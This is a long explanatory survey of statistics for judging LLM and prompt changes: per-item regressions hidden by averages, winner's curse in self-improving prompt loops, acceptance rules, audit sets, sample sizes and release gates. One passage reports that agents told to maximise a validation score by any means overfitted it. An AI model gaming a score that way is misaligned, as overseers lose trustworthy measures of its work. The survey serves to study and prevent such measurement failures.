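Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran old and new versions of two small models ten times on each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but by Cacioli's criterion the newer model did better on 15.3% of the questions and worse on 12.7%. It improved in economics, physics and psychology but declined in law, so a law firm that checked only the average would have missed the decline.

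For Llama 3 and 3.1, Cacioli also compared the ten runs with a single run of each version at temperature 0. The single runs missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, or 42%. They flagged 329 questions as changed, and 83 of those, or 25%, had not reliably changed. (Cacioli's summary describes this as flagging 25% of the unchanged questions, but 83 is only about 5% of those.)

These figures are rough because the criterion is lenient. It counts a question as reliably changed if the number of correct answers differs by at least two out of ten. If both versions solve a question half the time, their scores would differ by that much by chance in about half of all comparisons. The paper also reports inconsistent totals for Llama, with 426 changed questions in one part and 591 in another.

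Xu and Wu (2026) provide stronger evidence in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, a study of what happens when a company moves its software from one OpenAI model to the next. They ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times on each of 900 public benchmark items. They counted an item as changed only if its solve rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was significant after correcting for the number of items. When they shuffled the model labels at random 1,000 times, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no changed items.

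In all nine comparisons, covering three upgrade paths on three benchmarks, some items improved and others got worse. In the six comparisons where the average rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of the items got reliably worse. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average by 1.9 points, but 11.3% of the items improved and 8.3% got worse.

Xu and Wu also drew one run per model at random to see what a single comparison would have shown. Across the nine comparisons, 175 items went from right to wrong, but only half of those had reliably worsened. The single runs also missed more than half of the 202 items that had reliably worsened. Reading the items that went from right to wrong in a single run is still a good way to find faults, but their number is a poor estimate of how many items got worse.

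The rates would probably be lower on many other benchmarks, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. They left out MMLU-Pro because results on most of its items no longer vary. They also didn't test real production requests.

Some of the losses depended on the grader. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the IFBench score fell by 3.9 points under strict grading but by only 0.04 points when the grader ignored small differences in format. Format differences that a person might never notice could still break a program that reads the model's output.

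How much these hidden losses matter depends on what the items represent. If they are interchangeable examples of future requests, losing 8% of them and gaining a different 11% is an improvement. If some of them represent a customer's daily work or a safety requirement, the team can test those groups separately and require that no group's score drop by more than a set margin.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe a decision rule at Spotify that combines measures of success with "guardrail" measures, which must not get much worse. They show that adding guardrails doesn't require a stricter significance level for the guardrail tests. A candidate has to pass all of them, so adding another can't make a bad candidate more likely to get through.

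Adding guardrails raises the chance of rejecting a good candidate. With five independent guardrails and an 80% chance of passing each, a candidate that is truly no worse on any of them passes all five only 33% of the time. To pass all five 80% of the time, it needs about a 96% chance of passing each. At 20% discordance and a 3-point margin, that requires about 2,500 items per guardrail instead of 1,370.

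## What happens when one small set judges many changes in a row?

An engineer who pilots one new prompt risks being misled by luck once, but automatic prompt optimisers and self-improving agents take that risk dozens or hundreds of times. In each round, a language model called the proposer writes a few new versions of a prompt, a tool or a whole program. The system then applies the keep-if-better rule: it scores the new versions on a selection set, promotes the best one if it beats the incumbent, and starts the next round from the winner. Because graded items are expensive, most of these systems use the same selection set in every round.

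### How luck builds up

Suppose a loop tests four rewrites in each of 20 rounds on the same 50 items, and all 80 rewrites are exactly as good as the starting prompt. With 20% discordance and independent errors, the final incumbent will have a measured gain of about 11 points and a true gain of zero. This takes only about three promotions, roughly half of them in the first three rounds. Each promotion looks like further progress, but the final incumbent is just the prompt that scored highest by chance out of 81. With 500 items, the measured gain would be about 3.4 points.

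The result can be worse if the proposer learns from the scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case from machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit answers and see only a score. An entrant fills in 100 answer sheets at random for 50 true-or-false questions, keeps the sheets that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote on each question. That final sheet will score about 80% on these questions and 50% on any others. Each kept sheet is right slightly more often than chance on these questions, and the vote adds up the small advantages. A prompt optimiser also builds each new version from whatever scored well before, though it isn't trying to exploit the scores in this way.

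### A pre-registered test

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much of a loop's reported progress is real. Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model saw its current instruction and four mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction.

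After some exploratory runs, Hu and Tang fixed the design and five hypotheses in writing before starting the main study. The main study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight random seeds for every acceptance rule and set size. They scored the results on 600 held-out items. The mistakes the proposer saw came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the judging without giving the proposer more information.

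The table shows the results for keep-if-better, in percentage points. The excess is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items | Excess with 16 / 64 / 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
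| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058).

The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC in 15 of 16 seeds. On GSM8K, the improvement of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. There was probably little improvement to find on that task, since no rule or set size gained more than 3.1 points.

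After the loop had replaced its one-sentence starting instruction, most proposals lowered the score. In separate runs that scored every candidate on held-out items, only 4% to 39% of these later rewrites improved on their incumbent. On average, they lowered the score in every setting, by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

Teams usually start from a prompt that already works, so Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. With 16 selection items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the first half, so they treat the combined p-values as exploratory. Both halves gave similar results.

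### Lucky incumbents are hard to replace

A lucky incumbent keeps its inflated score for as long as the loop reuses the same items and scores. In the example with 80 equal rewrites, the final incumbent's score is 11 points too high. If the proposer then writes a prompt that is truly 5 points better, that prompt has only about a 9% chance of scoring higher. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. The effect is weaker when the new prompt is a light revision that also succeeds on the items the incumbent got right by luck.

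The pre-registered runs fit this explanation. With 16 items, promotions in the first round overstated the gain by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly what a bell-curve model of selection predicts. When the loop had already selected the incumbent on these items, promotions overstated the gain by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 the model would predict on fresh items. Every promotion adds its overstatement to the incumbent's excess, so the excess rose quickly and then levelled off. Relative to the starting prompt's excess, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten.

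Lock-in keeps out bad candidates as well as good ones. Hu and Tang drew fresh items for every round in an exploratory comparison on TREC with 64 items and three seeds. Promotions rose from 16 to 33, but the held-out gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. If most proposed changes are harmful, an incumbent's lucky high score may keep worse candidates from replacing it.

It is unclear whether lock-in also makes the loop reject real improvements. In the exploratory runs, 14% of candidates in the last ten rounds beat their incumbent by up to 1.8 points on the held-out items, and the loop promoted almost none of them. But 1.8 points is about one standard error on 600 items, so many of these candidates may have been no better than their incumbents.

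### Two prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang ran the same check on two widely available optimisers. GEPA gives a language model some failures from a training set and prompts it to write a better instruction. It scores promising candidates on a validation set, which it reuses throughout the run, and returns the highest-scoring one. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions at the start (16 in this study), then uses the validation scores so far to choose which one to test next. Both optimisers use the validation set as the selection set.

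The table gives average gains over five seeds, in percentage points. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 evaluations, and MIPROv2 had 24 trials on the full validation set.

| Optimiser and task | Reported, 16 items | Held-out, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Held-out, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
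| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's real gain hardly depended on the size of the validation set. Small sets use less of the budget per check, so the 16-item runs could request about ten times as many new instructions on the same budget, which seems to have made up for the less accurate judging. But the gains reported with small sets were too high. In new runs with 2,250 evaluations and 16 items, the reported gain on TREC was 45.0 points, while the held-out gain was 18.5. When GEPA started from a strong program, the reported gain was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, while the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

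These figures apply to a team that treats the optimiser's validation score as its result. They don't contradict GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

MIPROv2 chose from essentially the same instructions at both sizes, so the comparison isolates the effect of judging them on more items. On TREC, the instruction chosen with the larger set scored higher in all five seeds, by 5.6 points on average. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine instructions tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 returned the starting instruction.

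### Betting on each discordant item

The usual remedy for a careless acceptance rule is a stricter one. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that treats each comparison as a series of bets:

1. Start with a stake of 1 and run the incumbent and the candidate on the same items, one item at a time.
2. Ignore every item on which they agree.
3. Bet half the stake that the next discordant item will be a fix. A fix multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a break multiplies it by 0.5.
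4. Promote the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the items run out first, keep the incumbent.

Promotion takes at least eight fixes, because seven straight fixes bring the stake to only 17.1, while eight bring it to 25.6. With one break, promotion takes ten fixes, and with two breaks it takes eleven. The invented pilot, with seven fixes and three breaks, would end with a stake of 2.1.

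Stopping early would spoil an ordinary significance test. A team that recalculates the p-value after every item and stops when it falls below 0.05 gives luck many chances to produce a significant result. The betting test avoids this problem. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a discordant item is at best as likely to be a fix as a break. The stake after the next bet is then on average at most

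0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

times the stake before it. So the average stake over many useless candidates never rises above 1, whenever the team decides to stop. If more than one in 20 of them reached a stake of 20, stopping those candidates there would push the average above 1. At most 5% can therefore ever pass. Statisticians call a test with this property anytime-valid.

ZayxShawn states that the 5% limit on false promotions applies to a single decision, not a whole run. A loop that tests 200 useless candidates could still make up to ten false promotions on average. The proof also assumes that nobody chose the candidate because of its results on these items, which can't be guaranteed when a loop reuses one selection set.

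Betting half the stake also makes the test poor at finding small gains. In the long run, the stake grows only if more than 63% of the discordant items are fixes. If 20% of items are discordant, that requires a true gain above 5.2 points. A candidate with a true gain of 2 points will pass at most 16% of the time, however many items the team runs. With bets of a tenth of the stake, the test would eventually detect that gain, but it would need about 3,000 items on average.

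### What PACE achieved in its own tests

ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models solving GSM8K problems, using 40 items for selection and 120 separate items to audit each decision. A promotion counted as false if it didn't raise accuracy on the audit items. In the main test, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by at least 57 points. The other proposals were ordinary edits.

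Over five seeds, keep-if-better made three or more promotions per run, of which 42% were false for the 1.5B model and 30% for the 3B model. PACE made one promotion per run, always the right one. The 1.5B model ended with the same accuracy under both rules. The 3B model gained 74 points with PACE and 54 with keep-if-better, but the keep-if-better gain varied so much between seeds that ZayxShawn doesn't count the difference as established.

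An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did just as well as PACE here, so most of the benefit came from using a test at all. The benefit of early stopping was that PACE needed about 18% fewer evaluations than keep-if-better. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller gain of about 18 points, PACE captured 14 points of it. Keep-if-better captured all 18, but 17% of its promotions were false.

In a second test, there was no large gain to find, and the models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so their scores varied by chance. Keep-if-better made 13 to 21 promotions per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. With keep-if-better, the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, lost 4.9 points. PACE made fewer than one promotion per run and left accuracy almost unchanged.

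### Why a strict rule helped in one study and not in the other

Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with keep-if-better over whole runs, and none did better overall. The expected-value threshold, with its average and spread taken from earlier pilot runs, ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better on average with 16 items (p = 0.06). Select-then-confirm, which picks a candidate on half of the selection set and checks it on the other half, ended 1.6 points below. A one-sided McNemar test at the 5% level ended 7.4 points below on TREC with the 1.5B model and 12.3 below with the 7B model.

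Hu and Tang tested PACE as published only on single decisions with fresh items, not in that comparison. With 16 items, the average keep-if-better decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. PACE almost never promoted a change at that size, so its average decision barely moved accuracy, raising it by 0.02 points. With 128 items, both rules raised accuracy by about half a point per decision.

The size of the available gains probably explains much of the disagreement. ZayxShawn planted one very large improvement, which would be visible on almost any 40 items, while the TREC improvements came in several smaller steps. To promote a change on 16 items, the McNemar test needs at least five fixes and no breaks, which is a measured gain of 31 points. PACE would need eight fixes, or 50 points. Over 16 TREC runs, the McNemar test promoted three changes and keep-if-better promoted 41. On Banking77, where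 few rewrites helped, the McNemar test with 16 items promoted nothing, and this caused no loss.

The studies also emphasise different outcomes: ZayxShawn emphasises false promotions, and Hu and Tang emphasise final accuracy. A false promotion may do almost no harm. In ZayxShawn's test without a planted gain, every promotion of the 3B model under keep-if-better was false, yet its accuracy ended where it began. For Hu and Tang's 7B model with 256 items on TREC, 16 of the 54 promotions lowered held-out accuracy, but only three did so by 1.8 points or more.

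Lock-in may be another reason. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once on each item and reused that result, so an incumbent kept any lucky score and promotions became rare. PACE reruns the incumbent for every comparison. If ZayxShawn's keep-if-better runs also reran it, at a temperature of 0.7, a lucky score would not carry over to the next round, and almost any candidate could then beat the incumbent. That would help explain why those runs had 13 to 21 promotions each, while Hu and Tang's 16-item runs had fewer than three.

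A third study supports the idea that false promotions can be nearly harmless. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model tune a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. They used 30 seeds, and each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round. With 2,000 selection items, keep-if-better made 75 false promotions, nearly a fifth of its total promotions, and improved accuracy by 7.04 points. Their strict rule, REUSE, made no false promotions and improved accuracy by 7.02 points. A McNemar test at the 5% level made four and gained 6.45 points, but with 10,000 items it gained about as much as the other two rules.

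So the evidence that strict rules prevent useless changes is much stronger than the evidence that they lead to the highest accuracy. None of the three studies tested a loop on long agent tasks or production code, where each useless change also adds maintenance work.

### Auditing the final result

A team can measure a loop's real gain, whatever rule the loop uses, by scoring the starting and final prompts on items the loop never used. Hu and Tang call these items an audit set. Like any held-out set, it stays unbiased only if nobody uses it to choose between versions. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the gains that the loops reported were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical error (root mean square) of 15.5 points. An audit on 64 items removed the bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. The audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop itself used.

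The remaining error is close to the 5.6 points that the paired-comparison formula gives for 64 items at 20% discordance. The average true gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so an audit of this size can expose a false 20-point gain but can't distinguish a 3-point gain from a 6-point one. Doubling the audit set to 128 items lowered the error to 4.4 points. With 256 selection items, the loop's own report was off by only 4.7 points, which is more accurate than a 64-item audit would have been.

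Hu and Tang also tried shrinking each reported gain by a factor estimated from the loop's records, which needs no extra evaluations. This removed most of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points. The loop's records can't show the part of the error that all candidates share.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues propose SIREN, a method for reporting the result of a prompt search. After the search ends, SIREN takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and a separate pool of spare items, which it uses more intensively. It splits the pool in half at random, weights each prompt according to its score on one half, and measures the weighted average accuracy on the other. It averages the results over ten such splits. A bootstrap then gives an interval that includes the uncertainty from the weighting.

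Xu, Zhang and colleagues checked whether each method correctly identified prompts tuned by random search as better or worse than the default on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions. SIREN was right in 42 of 44 cases, and the winner's raw score in 21. This comparison favours SIREN because the reference answer uses SIREN's own weighting rule.

The weights are also nearly equal. In the main experiments, a prompt that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight, so the estimate is close to the shortlist's average accuracy. That may be too low for a team that will deploy only the best prompt. SIREN isn't a method for deciding which changes to promote.

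### Limiting what the loop can learn

Another group of remedies lets a loop reuse its items but restricts the feedback. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout. The analyst works freely on training data but can consult the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. If a result on the training data is close to the held-out result, Thresholdout only confirms it. Otherwise, it returns a value with random noise added.

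A confirmation reveals very little about the held-out items, so the set can answer an enormous number of questions as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often. The noise must be large enough to hide each item's contribution, so the method works better on large sets. On 50 items, where one item is worth 2 points, such noise would probably also hide most real gains from a prompt revision.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. In the version without settings to tune, the margin is one standard error of the paired difference, which would be about 6 points for the 50-item pilot. An entrant who submits random answer sheets rarely gets past the margin and so learns little to build on. In a simulated attack with 4,000 scored answers, an ordinary leaderboard became badly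 biased, while the Ladder's error stayed close to what chance alone would produce.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) reduced the feedback to a single bit, which told Claude-based agents only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. Across eight machine-learning tasks, these agents developed models at least as good as those from agents that saw full scores. This suggests that hiding the scores does little harm to a loop's results, at least on tasks like these.

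Restricted feedback also makes it possible to calculate how far accuracy on the selection set could be from true accuracy. With 50 attempts and seven improvements, the agent could have received at most about 14 million different sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one final model. The calculation allows for a misleading score by chance on any of these models. With 5,000 validation items, the error in accuracy is at most 4.7 points with 95% confidence. With 50 items, the same formula gives 47 points, which is too large to be useful.

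REUSE, the rule from Sun and colleagues, applies this counting to promotions. The proposer sees scores on separate development data, but from the selection set it learns only which candidate, if any, the rule promoted. The 5% chance of error is then divided among all the candidates that could have arisen. In round t, after p earlier promotions and with K candidates per round, each candidate's share is

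δ = 0.05 / ( t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1) )

C(t − 1, p) counts the ways the p promotions could be spread over the earlier rounds, and the powers of K count the possible winners at each promotion and the possible candidates now under test. The remaining factors divide the allowance between rounds and numbers of promotions so that the total stays below 5%. Every promotion in the run is then a true improvement with probability at least 95%.

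The drawback is that the test is very strict. In round 100, after three promotions and with eight candidates per round, δ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Even a candidate that fixed all 50 items of a 50-item set would fail the test. Sun and colleagues could use the rule because they had thousands of items and found their large improvements early.

### Why competitions survived years of reuse

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, mostly without such protections, and the damage has been surprisingly small. Improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over to new data. Bertran and colleagues cite two 2019 studies on this point, one of them Roelofs and colleagues' meta-analysis of competitions.

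Blum and Hardt saw the same in a Kaggle competition on judging photo quality. The public leaderboard used 3,600 items, and 200 teams made about 1,800 submissions. The top entries' public scores agreed with their scores on 8,400 private items to within chance error. When Blum and Hardt re-ranked the entries with the Ladder, only a few places in the top ten changed.

One reason is the size of the test sets. Sun and colleagues found that after 200 rounds, keep-if-better overstated the final gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 selection items and by 0.15 with 10,000. Another reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that competitors who care only whether a new entry scores well above their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

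Bertran and colleagues add that successful strategies tend to be simple. They had a language model compress an agent's strategy into 32 tokens, then gave only that description and the training data to a new agent, which largely matched the original's performance. A description that short can hold little information about the quirks of particular validation items.

The same agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents working from short descriptions could not reproduce those advantages. This check caught every overfitted checkpoint but wrongly flagged 9% of those that were not overfitted. The overfitting occurred even though the smallest validation sets had 5,000 items, a hundred times as many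 as a typical pilot.

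## What sample sizes and thresholds do teams use?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo cites the same review when stating that only 16% of benchmark papers report any statistics.

The percentage is approximate, since two reviewers who read the same 46 papers had an average agreement of 0.52 across all the review's questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review used random sampling for any of their items, so even when a paper reports error bars, they usually assume random sampling that didn't happen. The review covers research papers, whose authors may be more or less careful than a product team choosing a prompt.

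Common evaluation tools give teams little information about uncertainty. When Arawjo checked, Weave and promptfoo, two industry evaluation tools, showed no uncertainty estimates. Arawjo's own earlier tool, ChainForge, drew bar charts without error bars. LLM Comparator showed 95% intervals but not how it calculated them.

Teams often publish pass counts without the information a reader needs to calculate a confidence interval. HolmesGPT is an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud software, and its developers regularly post test results. In *January 22, 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 passed 58 of 70 cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 49, a gap of 13 points. A reader can't tell from these totals on how many cases the two models had different results. By the exact McNemar test, the gap is significant if that number is 17 or fewer and not significant if it is 19 or more.

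HolmesGPT's *Frontier 5* (2026) reports five iterations, totaling 100 runs per model. GPT-5.4 passed 79, DeepSeek V3.2 passed 77 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 70. If every iteration used the same 20 cases, the variances assumed earlier give a standard error of about 6.3 points for each gap, the same as for one run of 50 cases. GPT-5.4's 9-point lead over Gemini is then only 1.4 standard errors. But HolmesGPT describes these as quick tests to catch breaking changes, and 70 cases are enough to reliably detect a drop of about 15 points.

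### What laboratories and official bodies advise

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, but this advice is for early development. On 20 tasks, the smallest result that reaches significance on the exact test is six fixes and no breaks, a gain of 30 points. Even a candidate that never breaks a task has to fix about 37% of all tasks to pass that test 80% of the time.

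Anthropic separates two kinds of test set. A capability set starts with a low pass rate and measures progress on tasks the agent finds hard. A regression set should have a pass rate near 100% and shows whether the agent can still do what it used to do. Once an agent passes most of a capability set, those tasks can move to the regression set. A team that keeps using them to measure improvement will see only small gains, because few failures are left to fix.

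Anthropic also says it doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. Its example is CORE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found several faults that a larger sample would not have corrected, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. The model scored 95% after repairs and a switch to a less restrictive harness.

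OpenAI's advice is more general. One guide sets out three steps (specify, measure, improve) and says that definitive processes for evaluations built around one organisation's work "have yet to emerge". *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (OpenAI, 2025) recommends evaluating and refining prompts continuously. A team that does this with one small set of items will have the same selection problems as any self-improvement loop, even if people write all the prompts.

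According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals and for steps to reduce the errors of LLM judges. Reporting an interval does not by itself set a threshold for promotion. Such guidelines also often leave the choice of method to the reader, and the advice that does name methods tends to assume a large benchmark. For example, Keller and colleagues' work for NIST covers only right-or-wrong items, and they note that very small benchmarks limit what any standard method can do.

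### A benchmark that couldn't answer its own question

Basedash, which sells data-analysis software, has published an unusually detailed account of how it chooses between versions of its chat agent. The agent answers questions by writing database queries, and an LLM grades the answers. For about a year, the team compared versions by their average scores over three trials per question. Then it tested a model that was 70% cheaper than the current one. The cheaper model scored 55.9% and the current one scored 63.1%, with overlapping error bars.

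Basedash calculated that its minimum detectable effect was roughly 10 points. The cheaper model was about 7 points worse, and most of the changes the team shipped were worth 1 to 3 points. The team had been choosing between prompts based on differences far smaller than its tests could detect.

It then rebuilt the comparison. The new tool runs in four steps:

1. Subtract the incumbent's average score on each question from the candidate's, so that differences in difficulty cancel.
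2. Group questions that share underlying data, because a model that misreads one table may fail four questions at once.
3. Resample the groups, and the trials within each question, 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for the gain.
4. Report an improvement if the whole interval is above zero, a regression if it is all below zero, and "no reliable change" otherwise.

With this tool, the cheap model showed a loss of 7.3 points, with an interval from −14.6 to −0.2, and Basedash didn't switch. This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The interval implies a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the minimum detectable effect was still about 10 points. If the true loss is 7.3 points, a repeat of the same size would have only about a 50% chance of finding a significant loss. The interval excludes zero by only 0.2 points, and it may be too narrow. Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are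 few groups, and Basedash doesn't say how many questions or groups it has.

The second decision is harder to defend on statistical grounds. The tool reported no reliable change for another model that was 22% cheaper, and Basedash made that model the default, partly because it scored better on how it carried out the work. If the standard error was again about 3.7 points, the tool would miss a true loss of 5 points nearly three times in four. Basedash could have run a non-inferiority test on the same data, with a margin based on the saving.

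The third case was a prompt rewrite that gained 3.6 points, with an interval from −2.4 to +12.0. Basedash shipped it because scores rose by 45 points on ambiguous questions and by 22 on questions where the user corrects the agent, the two weaknesses the rewrite was meant to fix. Choosing those groups in advance is much better than searching for a group that improved. But Basedash gives no intervals for these two gains, and if the team studied these questions while writing the prompt, the questions belong to the selection set.

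One of the most useful changes, unrelated to intervals, was that the tool blocks comparisons between two runs if the benchmark version, test data or grading model differs. Looking at 12 trials per question was also useful because it exposed faults in the grading. One question asked whether a discount policy had been violated, and the grader failed any answer that mentioned the policy's ID, including the correct answer, which was that the policy had not been violated. Every model failed that question on every trial.

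### Set sizes for different jobs

Advice about set size varies partly because people use the sets for different purposes. *AI Evals*, a guide by the consultant Hamel Husain based on a course he taught with Shreya Shankar, gives separate figures for three of these purposes. It presents its recommendations as sharp opinions, not universal truths.

The first purpose is to find out how a product fails. The guide recommends collecting about 100 varied traces (complete records of a user's session with the product) and reading at least the first 30 without help from an AI. The reader continues past 100 as long as new traces reveal new kinds of failure. If the traces were a random sample, a problem that affects 3% of sessions would have a 60% chance of appearing at least once in 30 traces and a 95% chance in 100. So 100 traces is a sensible number for discovering problems, but far too small for measuring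 a 3-point change in their frequency.

Checking an LLM judge takes 100 to 200 human-labelled examples for each kind of failure. The guide recommends reserving 40% to 45% of them for a final test, with 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures if possible. Suppose the judge catches 36 of 40 failures in that test. The Wilson interval for its true detection rate is 77% to 96%. That range is narrow enough to reject a poor judge, but it leaves a lot of room for error in the scores an accepted judge later produces.

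Teams rerun the third set whenever they change the product. The guide says these sets often grow to 100 or more examples, chosen to cover important tasks and known faults. With 100 items and 20% discordance, a team can reliably detect a gain of 12.5 points. A set made of past failures isn't a random sample of requests, so its average score is a poor measure of how often users will be satisfied. It works better as a list of individual checks.

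Rao and Jaggi (2026), in *BUDGETBENCH*, match the number of items to the strength of the claim:

| Type of study | Items per task | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | 1–3 | The software runs and writes its logs |
| Pilot | 5–15 | The whole procedure works; obvious failures are visible |
| Focused ablation | 30–50 | Coarse comparisons with wide intervals |
| Benchmark paper | 100 or more | Rankings and paired differences |
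| Leaderboard | The full public set or a fixed hidden one | Ranking submissions and tracking change |

The advice for the two smallest kinds of study is sound. A smoke test or a 10-item pilot can show that something is broken, and Rao and Jaggi don't use either to rank anything. Their argument for 100 items is weaker because it rests largely on rounding. One answer out of 100 changes the score by only 1 point, but detecting a 1-point gain would take more than 15,000 items at 20% discordance.

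They used 50 multiple-choice questions to compare ways of fitting a long document into a limited prompt. With a 30-billion-parameter model, keeping only the newest part of the text lowered accuracy by 20 points compared with the full text, with an interval from −34 to −7. Retrieving only the relevant passages lowered it by 7 points, with an interval from −17 to +2. The widths of these intervals imply minimum detectable effects of about 14 to 19 points.

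They also ran a smoke test that looked fine before a larger check failed. A small Gemma model with retrieved passages answered two of three questions correctly, but at the same prompt length it got none right out of 20 questions chosen by a different rule. Random guessing among four options would get all 20 wrong only 0.3% of the time, so the model was probably not returning its answers in the expected form.

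Some teams use stages like these as a filter, testing every candidate on a few items and giving more items only to those that pass. A strict first stage can remove good candidates, because with 10 items, a candidate that is truly 5 points better than the incumbent will appear worse about 36% of the time (counting half of all ties as losses). A first stage of that size should therefore remove only candidates that crash or fail almost every item.

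### Automated release gates

Many software teams run tests automatically whenever someone changes the code, and block the change if a test fails. Several companies now treat prompts and models the same way. GitHub runs offline evaluations before any change to the production version of its Copilot coding assistant. Google's *Run evaluations* advises running regression tests on a fixed dataset before major deployments.

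The simplest gate is a fixed floor, such as 80% accuracy on 100 items. A system whose true accuracy is 75% will pass that gate about 15% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is exactly 80% will fail it nearly half the time. A floor also loses the benefit of pairing, because it doesn't compare the candidate with the incumbent on the same items. If the team sets the floor at the incumbent's best past score, which is probably inflated by luck, the winner's curse will bias every later decision.

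GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes how the company tested an LLM used to reduce false alarms in scans for leaked passwords and keys in code. Missing a real leak is worse than raising a false alarm, so a version could advance only if any fall in recall (the share of real leaks still flagged) from a known baseline stayed within a preset range. Among the versions that met this condition and the limits on cost and speed, GitHub chose the one that removed the most false alarms.

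GitHub doesn't publish the size of its dataset or the permitted fall in recall, so outsiders can't calculate the gate's error rates. As an invented example, suppose the set contains 200 real leaks, the two versions disagree on 10% of them, and the gate allows a measured fall of 2 points. The standard error of the measured difference is about 2.2 points, so the gate will reject about 19% of candidates that are truly as good as the incumbent and pass about 19% of those that have lost 4 points of recall. A non-inferiority test with the same 2-point margin would pass only 5% of candidates that have truly lost 2 points, but it would reject more than three-quarters of the equally good ones, because 200 leaks are too few for any rule to keep both error rates low.

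GitHub made one major change at a time and recorded the prompt, model, dataset and configuration for every run. Its final version removed 95% of the false alarms in the offline dataset. That figure is probably somewhat too high because GitHub also used the dataset to guide its revisions, but the reduction is too large to be explained by luck. GitHub treated the result as a reason to begin an online experiment, since it didn't prove how the system would behave in production.

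A stricter gate blocks a release if any item that used to pass now fails. This works for ordinary software, where a test normally gives the same result every time. But if a regression set has 100 items and an unchanged agent solves each of them 99% of the time, the agent will pass all 100 in only 37% of runs, and the gate will raise a false alarm in the other 63%. Engineers who see that many false alarms will soon start to ignore them.

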